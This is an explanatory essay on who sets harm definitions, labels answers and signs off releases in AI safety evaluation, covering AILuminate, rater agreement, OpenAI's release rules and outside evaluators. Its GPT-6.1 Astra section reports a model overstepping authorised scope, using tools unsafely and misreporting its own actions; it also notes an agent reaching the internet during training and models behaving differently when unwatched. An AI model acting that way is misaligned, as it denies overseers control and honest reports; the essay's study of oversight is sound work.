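# Who judges AI safety, and how to make safety benchmarks representative

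## Where human judgement enters an AI safety evaluation

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system gives harmful answers or could help someone do harm. Developers run these tests, and so do third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that examine its systems or safety practices. Many tests rely on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the system's answers. Each test item is a prompt, conversation or image on which somebody judges the system.

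A safety evaluation usually produces a number, such as 2% unsafe answers. Anyone with the same questions and scoring rule can more or less repeat the count, but the number still depends on human judgement. People decide what counts as unsafe, write the questions, judge at least a sample of the answers, and choose how low the figure must be to be acceptable.

Those choices can affect decisions about releasing models. Companies and governments partly rely on evaluations for these highly consequential decisions, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to shape. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice in which the US standards agency sought comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as only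 beginning to emerge.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published further guidance. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the steps of an evaluation in order. Evaluators state why they are testing, define what they want to measure, choose a benchmark that measures it, decide how to question the system and score its answers, run the test and look for errors. The guidance mainly concerns tests of what models can do, but a test for unsafe replies needs the same steps. The guidance does not cover how to build a benchmark or how to interpret the results, which is probably where people's values matter most.

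### From a definition of harm to a release

We can trace who is involved at most stages of the evaluation in AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit association MLCommons. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which tests how chatbots respond to prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable replies.

The first judgement is what to call harmful, which an MLCommons working group decided by consensus. Anyone could join the group, but most members were researchers and engineers. They settled on 12 hazard categories, from violent crimes to defamation and specialised advice, and wrote a standard that separates acceptable from unacceptable replies in each. Some of their decisions are easy to dispute. Medical advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is right. A false and damaging claim about a dead person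 passes if the person died at least 25 years ago. Social bias is not among the 12 hazards. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the team wrote its guidelines in line with US cultural norms and held no public comment period.

Next, somebody has to write the prompts. MLCommons considered more than 25 approaches and applications, invited six organisations to submit full proposals and hired three of them. They produced 24,000 English prompts, half for practice and half for official grading, with 1,000 per hazard in each half. The writers had in mind both naive users who ask outright and users who know a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Fifteen volunteers then checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism, at most 750 in total, spread over four languages.

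MLCommons was concerned that, for Hindi, these suppliers might rely on machine translation and a lay understanding of the culture. It therefore also commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write prompts on hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers, and wrote 1,000 prompts for each hazard.

Raters are people who judge test items or a system's answers to them. MLCommons contracted two companies to supply raters, and three people labelled each sampled answer as violating or not violating the standard. These were policy raters, whose task is to apply a written safety policy rather than their personal views. The guidelines told them to assume benign intent where a prompt or answer was truly ambiguous. This rule moves a whole class of doubtful answers into the safe category before the results are counted.

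The reference label, which is the verdict a benchmark treats as correct for an item, was the majority verdict of the three people. Researchers often call it ground truth, which overstates it a little, because the label records only that at least two of three people reading the same policy agreed.

These raters never see most of the answers that AILuminate grades. Their labels were used to tune a group of large language models, called LLM judges, which score the answers, and people check a small share of them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can shift an evaluation towards what machines score easily and away from what the evaluator set out to measure.

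Someone must also choose an aggregation rule, such as majority vote, to turn many ratings of an item into one verdict or a reported distribution. The same choice arises when an evaluator asks a system one question several times, and the network's guidance notes that the method of combining the results changes what the test measures. Suppose an assistant answers a question five times and one reply is unsafe. The item is safe under majority vote, 20% unsafe under averaging, and unsafe under a worst-case rule. The choice of rule depends on whether the evaluator cares about the typical reply or the worst one, which can't be determined statistically.

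AILuminate's developers faced a similar choice with their LLM judges, which can miss an unsafe answer or flag a safe one. They designed the judges to miss as few unsafe answers as possible and accepted a high rate of false alarms in return. That seems sensible for a safety test, but it is a preference that raises every score.

People also decide where to set the boundaries between grades. AILuminate has five grades. A system earns "Excellent" if at most 0.1% of its answers violate the standard. The other four grades depend on the system's percentage of violating answers divided by that of a reference system, which is built from the two best-scoring models among those that are fairly small and openly available. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor".

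If, for example, the reference system violates the standard in 2% of its answers and a new assistant does so in 2.5%, the ratio is 1.25 and the assistant is graded "Good". On 12,000 prompts, the assistant would give 300 violating answers. If the reference system later improves to 1%, the ratio rises to 2.5 and the assistant drops to "Fair", even though it still gives 300 violating answers. A buyer can therefore use the grade mostly to compare a system with others on the market. Whether 300 violating answers is tolerable is a separate question, and the people who might receive those answers had no part in setting the threshold. False alarms inflate the violation rates of both systems, so much of that error cancels out in the ratio. It doesn't cancel out for "Excellent", which is based on an absolute percentage.

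Someone then has to interpret the result. Ghosh and colleagues want the overall grade to help nontechnical people answer yes-or-no questions such as "Should I release this system?" A careful reader would hesitate to answer from the grade alone, because the margin of error can span more than one grade and the test covers only single exchanges, with no expert attackers. Scores can also miss harms that appear in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of models that researchers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

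The last judgement is the sign-off, in which named people or a body decide to allow a system's release or use. Whoever signs accepts the remaining risk on behalf of everyone the system will reach. Companies often set the level of risk they will tolerate only implicitly, through their policies and habits. Much effort goes into the labels, but Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

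### Measuring how far raters agree

If reference labels come from people, it matters whether different people would have given the same ones. Inter-rater reliability is how much raters agree beyond chance. The correction for chance is necessary because most chatbot replies are safe, so two raters who mark nearly everything "safe" will agree nearly all the time, even if they have hardly read the replies.

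Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives one widely used measure:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often the raters differ. Expected disagreement is how often they would differ if their ratings were unrelated to the items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters disagree more than expected by chance. The measure works for any number of raters and can be used when some ratings are missing.

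In his simplest example, two observers, Meg and Owen, each give ten items a 0 or a 1. If we read 0 as "safe" and 1 as "unsafe", both observers mark five items as safe and one as unsafe. They disagree on the other four, with Owen alone marking three as unsafe and Meg alone marking one.

The two raters agree on six items and differ on four, so observed disagreement is 0.4. Expected disagreement is the chance that two of the 20 ratings, drawn at random, differ. Fourteen ratings are "safe" and six are "unsafe", so that chance is (2 × 14 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.442, which Krippendorff gives as 0.095. Agreement on six items out of ten is therefore barely better than chance here. Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8 before they rely on such data, and treat values between 0.667 and 0.8 as good enough for tentative conclusions.

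The gap between raw agreement and alpha widens when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 replies and each marks five as unsafe, with no overlap. They agree on 90 replies but disagree on all ten that either of them marked as unsafe, and their alpha is about −0.05.

Alpha treats raters as interchangeable, so a low value could come from careless raters or from careful ones who disagree. A high value doesn't prove that the labels are right, because raters who share a background can agree perfectly and share a blind spot. It also doesn't show whether the panel, the whole group of raters in an evaluation, is representative in any sense.

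### Three jobs for a human judge

A company may state that humans judged its system, and the statement means little until one knows which job those humans had.

A rater reads answers from a test and labels each one safe or unsafe. Her labels contribute to a score, either directly or by helping to tune an LLM judge that produces it. She has no say in how others use them.

A reviewer of outputs checks individual replies while the system is in use. The reviewer could be a nurse who reads a drafted message before it goes to a patient, or a moderator who looks at a conversation that a filter has flagged. They can stop or correct a reply, but someone else normally decides whether the system should be running at all.

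The person accountable for a system's release decides whether to release it. They judge the system as a whole, usually from scores and summaries, and may never have read any of the test answers.

The usual terms make these jobs easy to confuse. The description of AILuminate uses "humans in the loop" for people who confirm the LLM judges' verdicts on a subset of answers, so they are raters. In a hospital, the phrase would more naturally mean the nurse.

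The number of people involved can also vary greatly. Suppose a company wants to release a chat assistant to a population that is 70% group A, 20% group B and 10% group C. The groups might differ in language, age, religion or anything else that could affect what people find harmful. Before release, the company must test whether the assistant's replies are safe.

If a company collects 12,000 replies from its assistant, as many as there are prompts in AILuminate's official set, and shows each one to three raters, it gets 36,000 ratings. At 18 replies per rater, it needs 2,000 raters. Three executives might then approve the release in one meeting. The company could truthfully announce that 2,000 people had judged the assistant's safety, although none of them had defined harm, set the pass mark or had a vote on the release.

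Having 2,000 raters also would not guarantee that someone from each of the three groups rates every reply. If the company picks the three raters for each reply at random from the population, all three will come from group A for about a third of replies (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343), and about 73% of replies will have no rater from group C (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729).

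## Who approves an AI system for release today

When a company says it has approved a model for release, we can trace the decision by asking who set the threshold, who produced the evidence, who interpreted it, and who could have blocked the release. In the imaginary company with 2,000 raters and three executives, suppose the safety team sets a limit of 1% unsafe answers, the raters label the model's answers, an analyst summarizes the labels in two pages, and the executives vote. The executives can block the release, but they have only the analyst's summary to base their decision on.

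Sometimes the answer to all four questions is the same small group, and then nobody else is in a position to notice its mistakes. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published its rules for release decisions, so we can check how close it comes to this arrangement.

### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI sets its own thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, above which a model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, above which it needs them even during development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human help.

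These thresholds cover severe harm, which OpenAI defines in the *Preparedness Framework* as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, sets a much lower bar and includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A chatbot that defames someone or gives one person dangerous medical advice falls far below both definitions. OpenAI says it has other safeguards for lesser harms, but the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't specify who signs off on those.

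OpenAI can also change the thresholds. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The 2025 rules called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. OpenAI set out stronger safeguards and released Astra. That may well have been reasonable, but OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were enough for its own model to proceed.

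Competition can affect the standard too. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to adjust its own safeguards. It must first judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. In late November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers share capability thresholds, so that careful companies don't lose out. The proposal, covered in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, is more or less an admission that one company's threshold is under pressure from other companies.

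OpenAI's staff run the core tests. Most are automated, and some are slower "deep dives" that may involve outside experts. Third parties test a model's capabilities if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and if such testing is "available and feasible". The newer OpenAI document likewise states only that the company "may" seek input from external experts. There is some doubt about who does the internal work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

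OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reviews and interprets reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards for each release that the framework covers. The group can recommend release, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. It can also ask for independent expert opinions, but it doesn't have to.

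OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. They can decide without the advisory group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". They also appoint the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. An adviser who keeps recommending against release therefore depends on the person they advise for reappointment. This probably affects some advisers' judgement at times, though the framework also gives employees a channel for reporting violations.

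The board's Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, sits above the chief executive and oversees major model releases, according to OpenAI (2025). It can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse "where necessary". But the framework doesn't require the committee to approve a release beforehand. So the answer to all four questions is OpenAI, and only members of its board can overrule its chief executive.

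### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October 2026. The model was supposed to handle complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release after internal tests.

The release threshold is the hardest part to determine. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Neither failing corresponds to a High or Critical threshold in OpenAI's 2025 framework. OpenAI listed deception there as a capability it was still researching, but set no pass mark for it. The bar seems to have been an additional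 standard for how well a model follows human intentions, and the press accounts give no number for it.

The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, and in some cases turned to external tools when that could be unsafe. It also gave less reliable accounts of its own actions than its predecessor. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse in two safety evaluations, but the Journal did not report which ones. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the comparison or judge how large the drop was.

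Someone then had to weigh these results against the new model's reduced "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between a more persistent model and one that avoids unauthorised actions. Persistence and overstepping overlap, because an agent that works around obstacles will sometimes work around one that was there for a reason. How much overstepping to accept in return for finished work is a value judgement, and the users it would affect had no formal part in making it.

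It isn't clear who refused approval. Rai, Digital Trends, Mint and The Free Press Journal all attribute the decision to OpenAI as a company, and Jain is the only person they quote on it. Under the published rules, the decision belonged to the chief executive or a designate. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI writes that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. The post doesn't specify whether either body considered GPT-6.1 Astra.

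Several outlets wrote that OpenAI had scrapped or abandoned the model, while the November post says OpenAI held it back because it needed more time to meet the company's standards. On either account, OpenAI gave up a major product launch the day before its developer conference, so internal control can stop a release. It is much harder to tell whether it does so often enough, because outsiders hear about a refusal mainly when the company or a journalist publicises it, and they can't compare the refused models with the approved ones.

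### Approving, questioning and stopping

A person who approves a system may have a lot of influence over it or almost none. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes this difference mathematically using oracle machines, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine works alone until it must consult something outside itself, called the oracle, and then continues with the answer. In the paper, the oracle is a person.

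Consulting a person doesn't guarantee that the answer matters. Chiodo and colleagues call a consultation a "real query" only if different answers leave the machine with different sets of possible results. They also let the person halt the machine at any consultation, but this option alone doesn't make the consultation a real query, because a halted machine produces no result.

Suppose x is the case to be decided, and f(q) is the person's answer to a question q. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three arrangements:

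- **Trivial monitoring:** result = g(x). The machine makes no real queries and computes the same result whoever is watching. The person can only let it through or halt it.
- **Endpoint action:** result = f(q(x)). The machine works its way to one question, q(x), and the person's answer is the result.
- **Involved interaction:** a₁ = f(q₁(x)), then a₂ = f(q₂(x, a₁)), and so on. Each new question can depend on the earlier answers, and the result depends on the whole exchange.

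One example is a route planner for a driver. It can present one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the route with the driver from the start, including when and where to go. A planner could in principle replace a fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions with one choice at the end, but the menu would have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) routes, too many for any driver to read.

Chiodo and colleagues wrote about systems in use and left out development, so applying their account to a release stretches it a little, but it still seems to fit well. If our three executives receive a finished assistant and a two-page summary, and can only approve or reject, they are trivially monitoring. If they choose between a full release, a limited one and a release with extra safeguards, they perform an endpoint action. Their involvement is interactive if they can ask why the assistant fails for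 group C, order a new test, see the result and demand a change. An executive who can only press "approve" has less influence than any of these, because the assistant is released whatever the executive thinks.

Under OpenAI's rules, the Safety Advisory Group can question the evidence and ask for more, but it can't stop a release. The chief executive can both question the evidence and stop a release, and so can the board if it chooses to review the decision. A statement that "the safety committee reviewed the model" can therefore be true even if the committee objected.

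Even a real power to stop a system may be useless in practice. Chiodo and colleagues cite earlier work saying that an effective overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that match the purpose of the oversight. They illustrate how oversight can fail with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. A driver employed to take over if something went wrong sat at the wheel, and the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without needing her to intervene. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision and misclassified the pedestrian for the next 4.1 seconds. Its first warning to the driver, who was looking down, came 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. The driver took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, and she was held liable,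 not Uber.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, which this example seems to support. But they find that when a person and a machine have gone back and forth many times, it is hard to tell whose contribution caused a failure. A single approval at the end is easy to attribute, even though the approver may have understood very little. Similarly, staged safety reviews give people more chances to intervene but may make it harder to establish who decided.

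### What outside evaluators can do

Third-party evaluators mostly influence a release through the information they provide. They can think of tests that the developer didn't, and may know more about a field such as biology. They usually get little time to evaluate a model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI to spend five business days evaluating Astra before its public release. It reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

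Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says the notice is short because companies can almost dictate the terms. An evaluator who refuses those terms loses access to the model.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to improve on this by working inside the company with access similar to its employees'. After AI agents repeatedly attacked real websites during tests in 2026, the heads of several leading developers called for embedded evaluators. In mid-September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced the first such arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture.

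The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, responded on 18 September with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories ask that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They say no developer should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. They also want companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.

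Under the remaining conditions, evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. They should be able to speak to the board unfiltered and publish their findings after a time-limited redaction process that protects only interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. They also need protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues even if their report is unflattering.

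The letter's demanding conditions would give outsiders a much stronger power to question a release, but no power to stop it. An evaluator who met all of them could see nearly everything, go straight to the board and tell the public, but the company could still release the model.

The first embedded arrangement already looks doubtful under the Forum's condition on other business. Accenture has a separate agreement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools in large companies, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest. Whether this business is "significant" in the Forum's sense depends on its size, but a firm that earns money when customers adopt Claude has at least some reason not to alarm them.

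Evaluators who take no fee can also have conflicts of interest. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, says it accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, but it has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing power encourage it to stay on cordial terms with them. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard the same worry from evaluators who want companies to give them access again, and she asks what they avoid saying as a result.

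Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. In KERO's *California creates independent AI auditors*, Milad Pira, a professor at California State University, Bakersfield, puts less weight on who pays than on whether an auditor can tell the truth without suffering for it. A common fund would help mainly by addressing his concern, since an auditor would no longer lose the next contract for being honest, though the company would still control access to the model.

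Using independent evaluators also won't make the tests reliable. Researchers told NPR that results often fail to predict how a model will behave in the real world. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test how they act when they think nobody is watching. Outside evaluators and company employees both face this problem.

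### The case for internal control

There are decent reasons to keep the final decision inside the company. Ziosi (2026) acknowledges in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on Californian policy, that developers hold much of the relevant technical expertise. Employees can also follow a model through months of training, whereas SecureBio had four business days.

Whoever oversees an AI system needs to act quickly when something goes wrong. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot during training. The monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. An outside committee would probably have taken longer to stop it.

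Each additional person with access to an unreleased model also increases the risk of a leak. Legal responsibility is another concern, because an evaluator with a veto could block a product without answering for the consequences. OpenAI names one of its companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC, as responsible for complying with California's law, and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, for the European Union's code of practice.

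These arguments support letting insiders stop a model quickly much more strongly than they support letting insiders alone release one. A release can usually wait. OpenAI, for example, was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in mid-November. Companies also have some control over how much outsiders know, because they decide how early to give them access. The objection about responsibility is harder to answer, but lawmakers could partly address it by making evaluators liable for what they miss.

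### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, leaves the main decisions to developers. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check their claims, an approach Ziosi describes as "trust but verify". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's attempt to comply. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

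In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI evaluators. SB 813 sets standards for the "independent verification organizations" that would employ them, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. According to KERO, auditors may not evaluate systems they helped to design, and a company may not hire its auditors for 12 months after the audit. Pira adds that auditors are liable if they fail to flag a serious problem. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend, by November 2026, whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators and what should count as an adequate audit.

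NPR reported at the end of September 2026 that no law yet required third-party evaluation. Illinois's SB 315 should change this by requiring annual audits from 2028. The Frontier Act, proposed in Congress, would add testing requirements to federal law. For now, federal policy relies on a voluntary accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September. They pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

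The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers engage third-party evaluators but doesn't require it, according to NPR. It does require developers to design high-risk systems, such as some of those used in employment and law enforcement, so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. The EU's data protection law also generally prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Chiodo and colleagues interpret "effective" and "meaningful" in these rules and their guidance as excluding trivial monitoring. They cite a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, in which the courts treated a process as automated even though a person formally made the last decision. Neither rule applies this standard of oversight to the executives who approve a release.

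Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements would discourage companies from testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replies that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess a system only because the law requires it, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Both could be right, in which case a lot depends on how strict the minimum requirements are.

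Accounts of the California laws, the White House accord and the EU's duties describe rules about independence, testing and oversight, but they mention no rule about whom an evaluator must represent. An audit firm could satisfy all the reported independence rules with staff all from one city and one profession. The Forum letter's signatories want "differing viewpoints" from several expert organisations, but they don't ask for a place for affected people, meaning those who bear a system's harms whether or not they use it.

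Pira warns businesses in Kern County, California, that developers often test systems on people from other communities, so a tool that has passed an audit may still work badly for local residents. An honest auditor could miss the problem because they had no reason to check for it.

### Who sits on these bodies

Developers publish some figures about the people who test their models. In a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to provoke harmful behaviour, tested GPT-4o before its launch. They came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them, and had access to versions of the model for several months.

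The red teamers were a far broader group than three executives, but we can't tell from the totals how balanced the group was. If there were exactly 100 people from 29 countries, 72 could have come from a single country. Red teamers supply evidence, but under OpenAI's rules they have no vote on what to do with it.

The published rules contain even less detail about the people who interpret the evidence. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "provides a diversity of perspectives", but doesn't specify which perspectives or how it selects for them. The group's membership rules don't include the number of members or their names, professions or nationalities. The Frontier Risk Council, which OpenAI announced in December 2025, was to add outside advisers, whom Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, describes as experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners. They would bring more expertise,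 but probably of a kind that the company already values.

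## Who writes and labels safety benchmarks, and how to check

The executives who approve a release usually rely on benchmark scores, and the people who write and label the benchmarks are often harder to identify than the executives. An outsider can learn a fair amount about these writers and labelers from public documents, and it helps to look for specific facts and note which are missing.

### How to audit the people behind a benchmark

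It is easiest to follow the order in which the developers did the work.

1. Find out who chose the harm categories. Look for their names, employers and countries, and check whether any of them work for companies whose systems the benchmark grades. Check too whether outsiders could comment before the list became final.
2. Find out who wrote the items, and in which language. A Hindi prompt may come from a Hindi speaker or from translation software, and the two may test different things.
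3. Find out who labelled the answers. The developers should state how many raters there were, how they recruited them, which languages the raters speak and what they know about the subject. Age, nationality and similar facts matter most for questions on which people tend to disagree, such as hate speech.
4. Read the raters' instructions, and look for any training and the rate of pay. A summary of the instructions isn't enough, because it may leave out the rule that settles doubtful cases.
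5. Find out how the developers handled disagreement. This requires the number of raters per item, a measure of their agreement, and the rule that produced the reference label.

The auditor can mark each fact as reported, not reported or not applicable, and copy out the sentence that supports each answer so that others can check it. Work that isn't reported may still have been done. For example, a company may have trained its raters for weeks without thinking to mention it, so the auditor should ask if the answer matters.

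### What researchers report about their raters

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is an audit of this kind. It covers 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The papers contained 2,667 annotation tasks, each defined as people labeling the same material under the same instructions. Counting tasks separately is sensible because researchers may describe the experts who built their dataset in detail but barely mention the students who later judged a model's answers.

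The team searched titles and abstracts for 34 keywords, such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation". Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model from Google, then read the papers in full and filled in a form with 26 categories for each task. To check the model, 12 people hand-coded 72 tasks from another 41 papers, with at least two people on each paper, and then resolved their disagreements. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.606 between the model and the resolved answers, and 0.585 between people working separately.

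The model therefore did about as well as a person, but both values fall below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Reliability also varied a lot between categories, with the human coders agreeing well on whether a paper gave the raters' ages (0.949) but poorly on how expert the raters were (0.353). Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague descriptions in the papers, which seems plausible. I would trust the overall pattern more than the model's coding of any single paper.

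Researchers usually reported where they found their raters (90.4% of tasks), how expert the raters were (86.5%) and how many items they labelled (86.0%). They released usable guidelines for only 34.1% of tasks, reported language proficiency for 24.0% and mentioned training for 18.7%. A reader will often learn that the raters were students, but not whether they were trained for the task or fluent in the language. The 90.4% figure is somewhat uncertain because agreement between the model and the human coders on recruitment was weak (0.384). Some of that disagreement may be about which kind of group did the work, rather than whether the paper mentioned it.

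Reporting has improved, though from a low base in some categories:

| Share of tasks for which researchers reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Total number of raters | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Whether raters were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |

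In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data, labelling and ethics. Reporting was already improving, and it improved more slowly afterwards. This gives little support to the idea that a checklist alone would fix the documentation of safety benchmarks. It doesn't prove that the checklist failed, though, because a similar one that another conference introduced in 2021 may have already changed authors' habits.

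Throughout the period, researchers gave less detail when people evaluated a model's output than when people built a dataset. This is worrying for safety testing, which often relies mainly on judgements of a model's output. Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech and bias gave no more detail overall than other papers, even though raters' backgrounds matter more for those topics.

The audit covers language research in general. Its keyword search favours papers that feature human labelling prominently, so reporting across the whole field may be worse than these figures suggest. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also stress that failing to report a practice isn't evidence that it didn't happen, so we can't infer from the 18.7% figure that most raters had no training.

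### Turning the audit into a score

Kunilovskaya and colleagues summarise each task with a reporting score:

reporting score = attributes reported ÷ attributes applicable

Ten attributes apply to every task: the guidelines, recruitment, training, expertise, language proficiency, education, number of raters, number of items, pay, and any later filtering of the labels. Five more apply to subjective tasks: age, gender, country of residence, country of origin, and political orientation. Another six, such as agreement between raters and the screening of crowdworkers, count only where they make sense and aren't redundant.

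Suppose a company asks one of its moderators to label 500 chatbot replies as hateful or not. With only one rater and no crowdworkers, the attributes about rater disagreement and crowdworker screening don't apply, which leaves 15. The company publishes its guidelines and reports that the rater was a staff moderator, the moderator's training and pay, and the numbers of raters and replies. It omits the other nine, including the moderator's languages, so it scores 6 ÷ 15 = 0.40.

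If the company used three moderators and published the same facts, its score would fall because it would now also be missing a measure of agreement between raters, even though three raters provide better evidence than one. The score also gives every attribute equal weight, so omitting the raters' language proficiency lowers it as much as omitting their education. It works reasonably well as a count of gaps, but it would be a poor way to rank benchmarks by quality.

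### What an audit of AILuminate finds

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark described earlier, has unusually long documentation, so it is a fair test of how much an outsider can learn.

The people who chose the harms are the easiest to find because the paper's byline lists the contributors and their employers. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which scores benchmarks on how well they guard against known failures, reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers were involved. Most work for companies and universities in the United States and Europe, and a few work elsewhere, such as at Makerere University in Uganda.

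The byline also shows a conflict of interest. The contributors include staff of Google and Meta, and one of the three chairs works at Google. Both companies' systems were among the first MLCommons chose to grade, and companies that sponsored the work could have their own included. The working group's consensus rule makes it harder for one company to shape the standard in its favour, but an auditor should still record the overlap.

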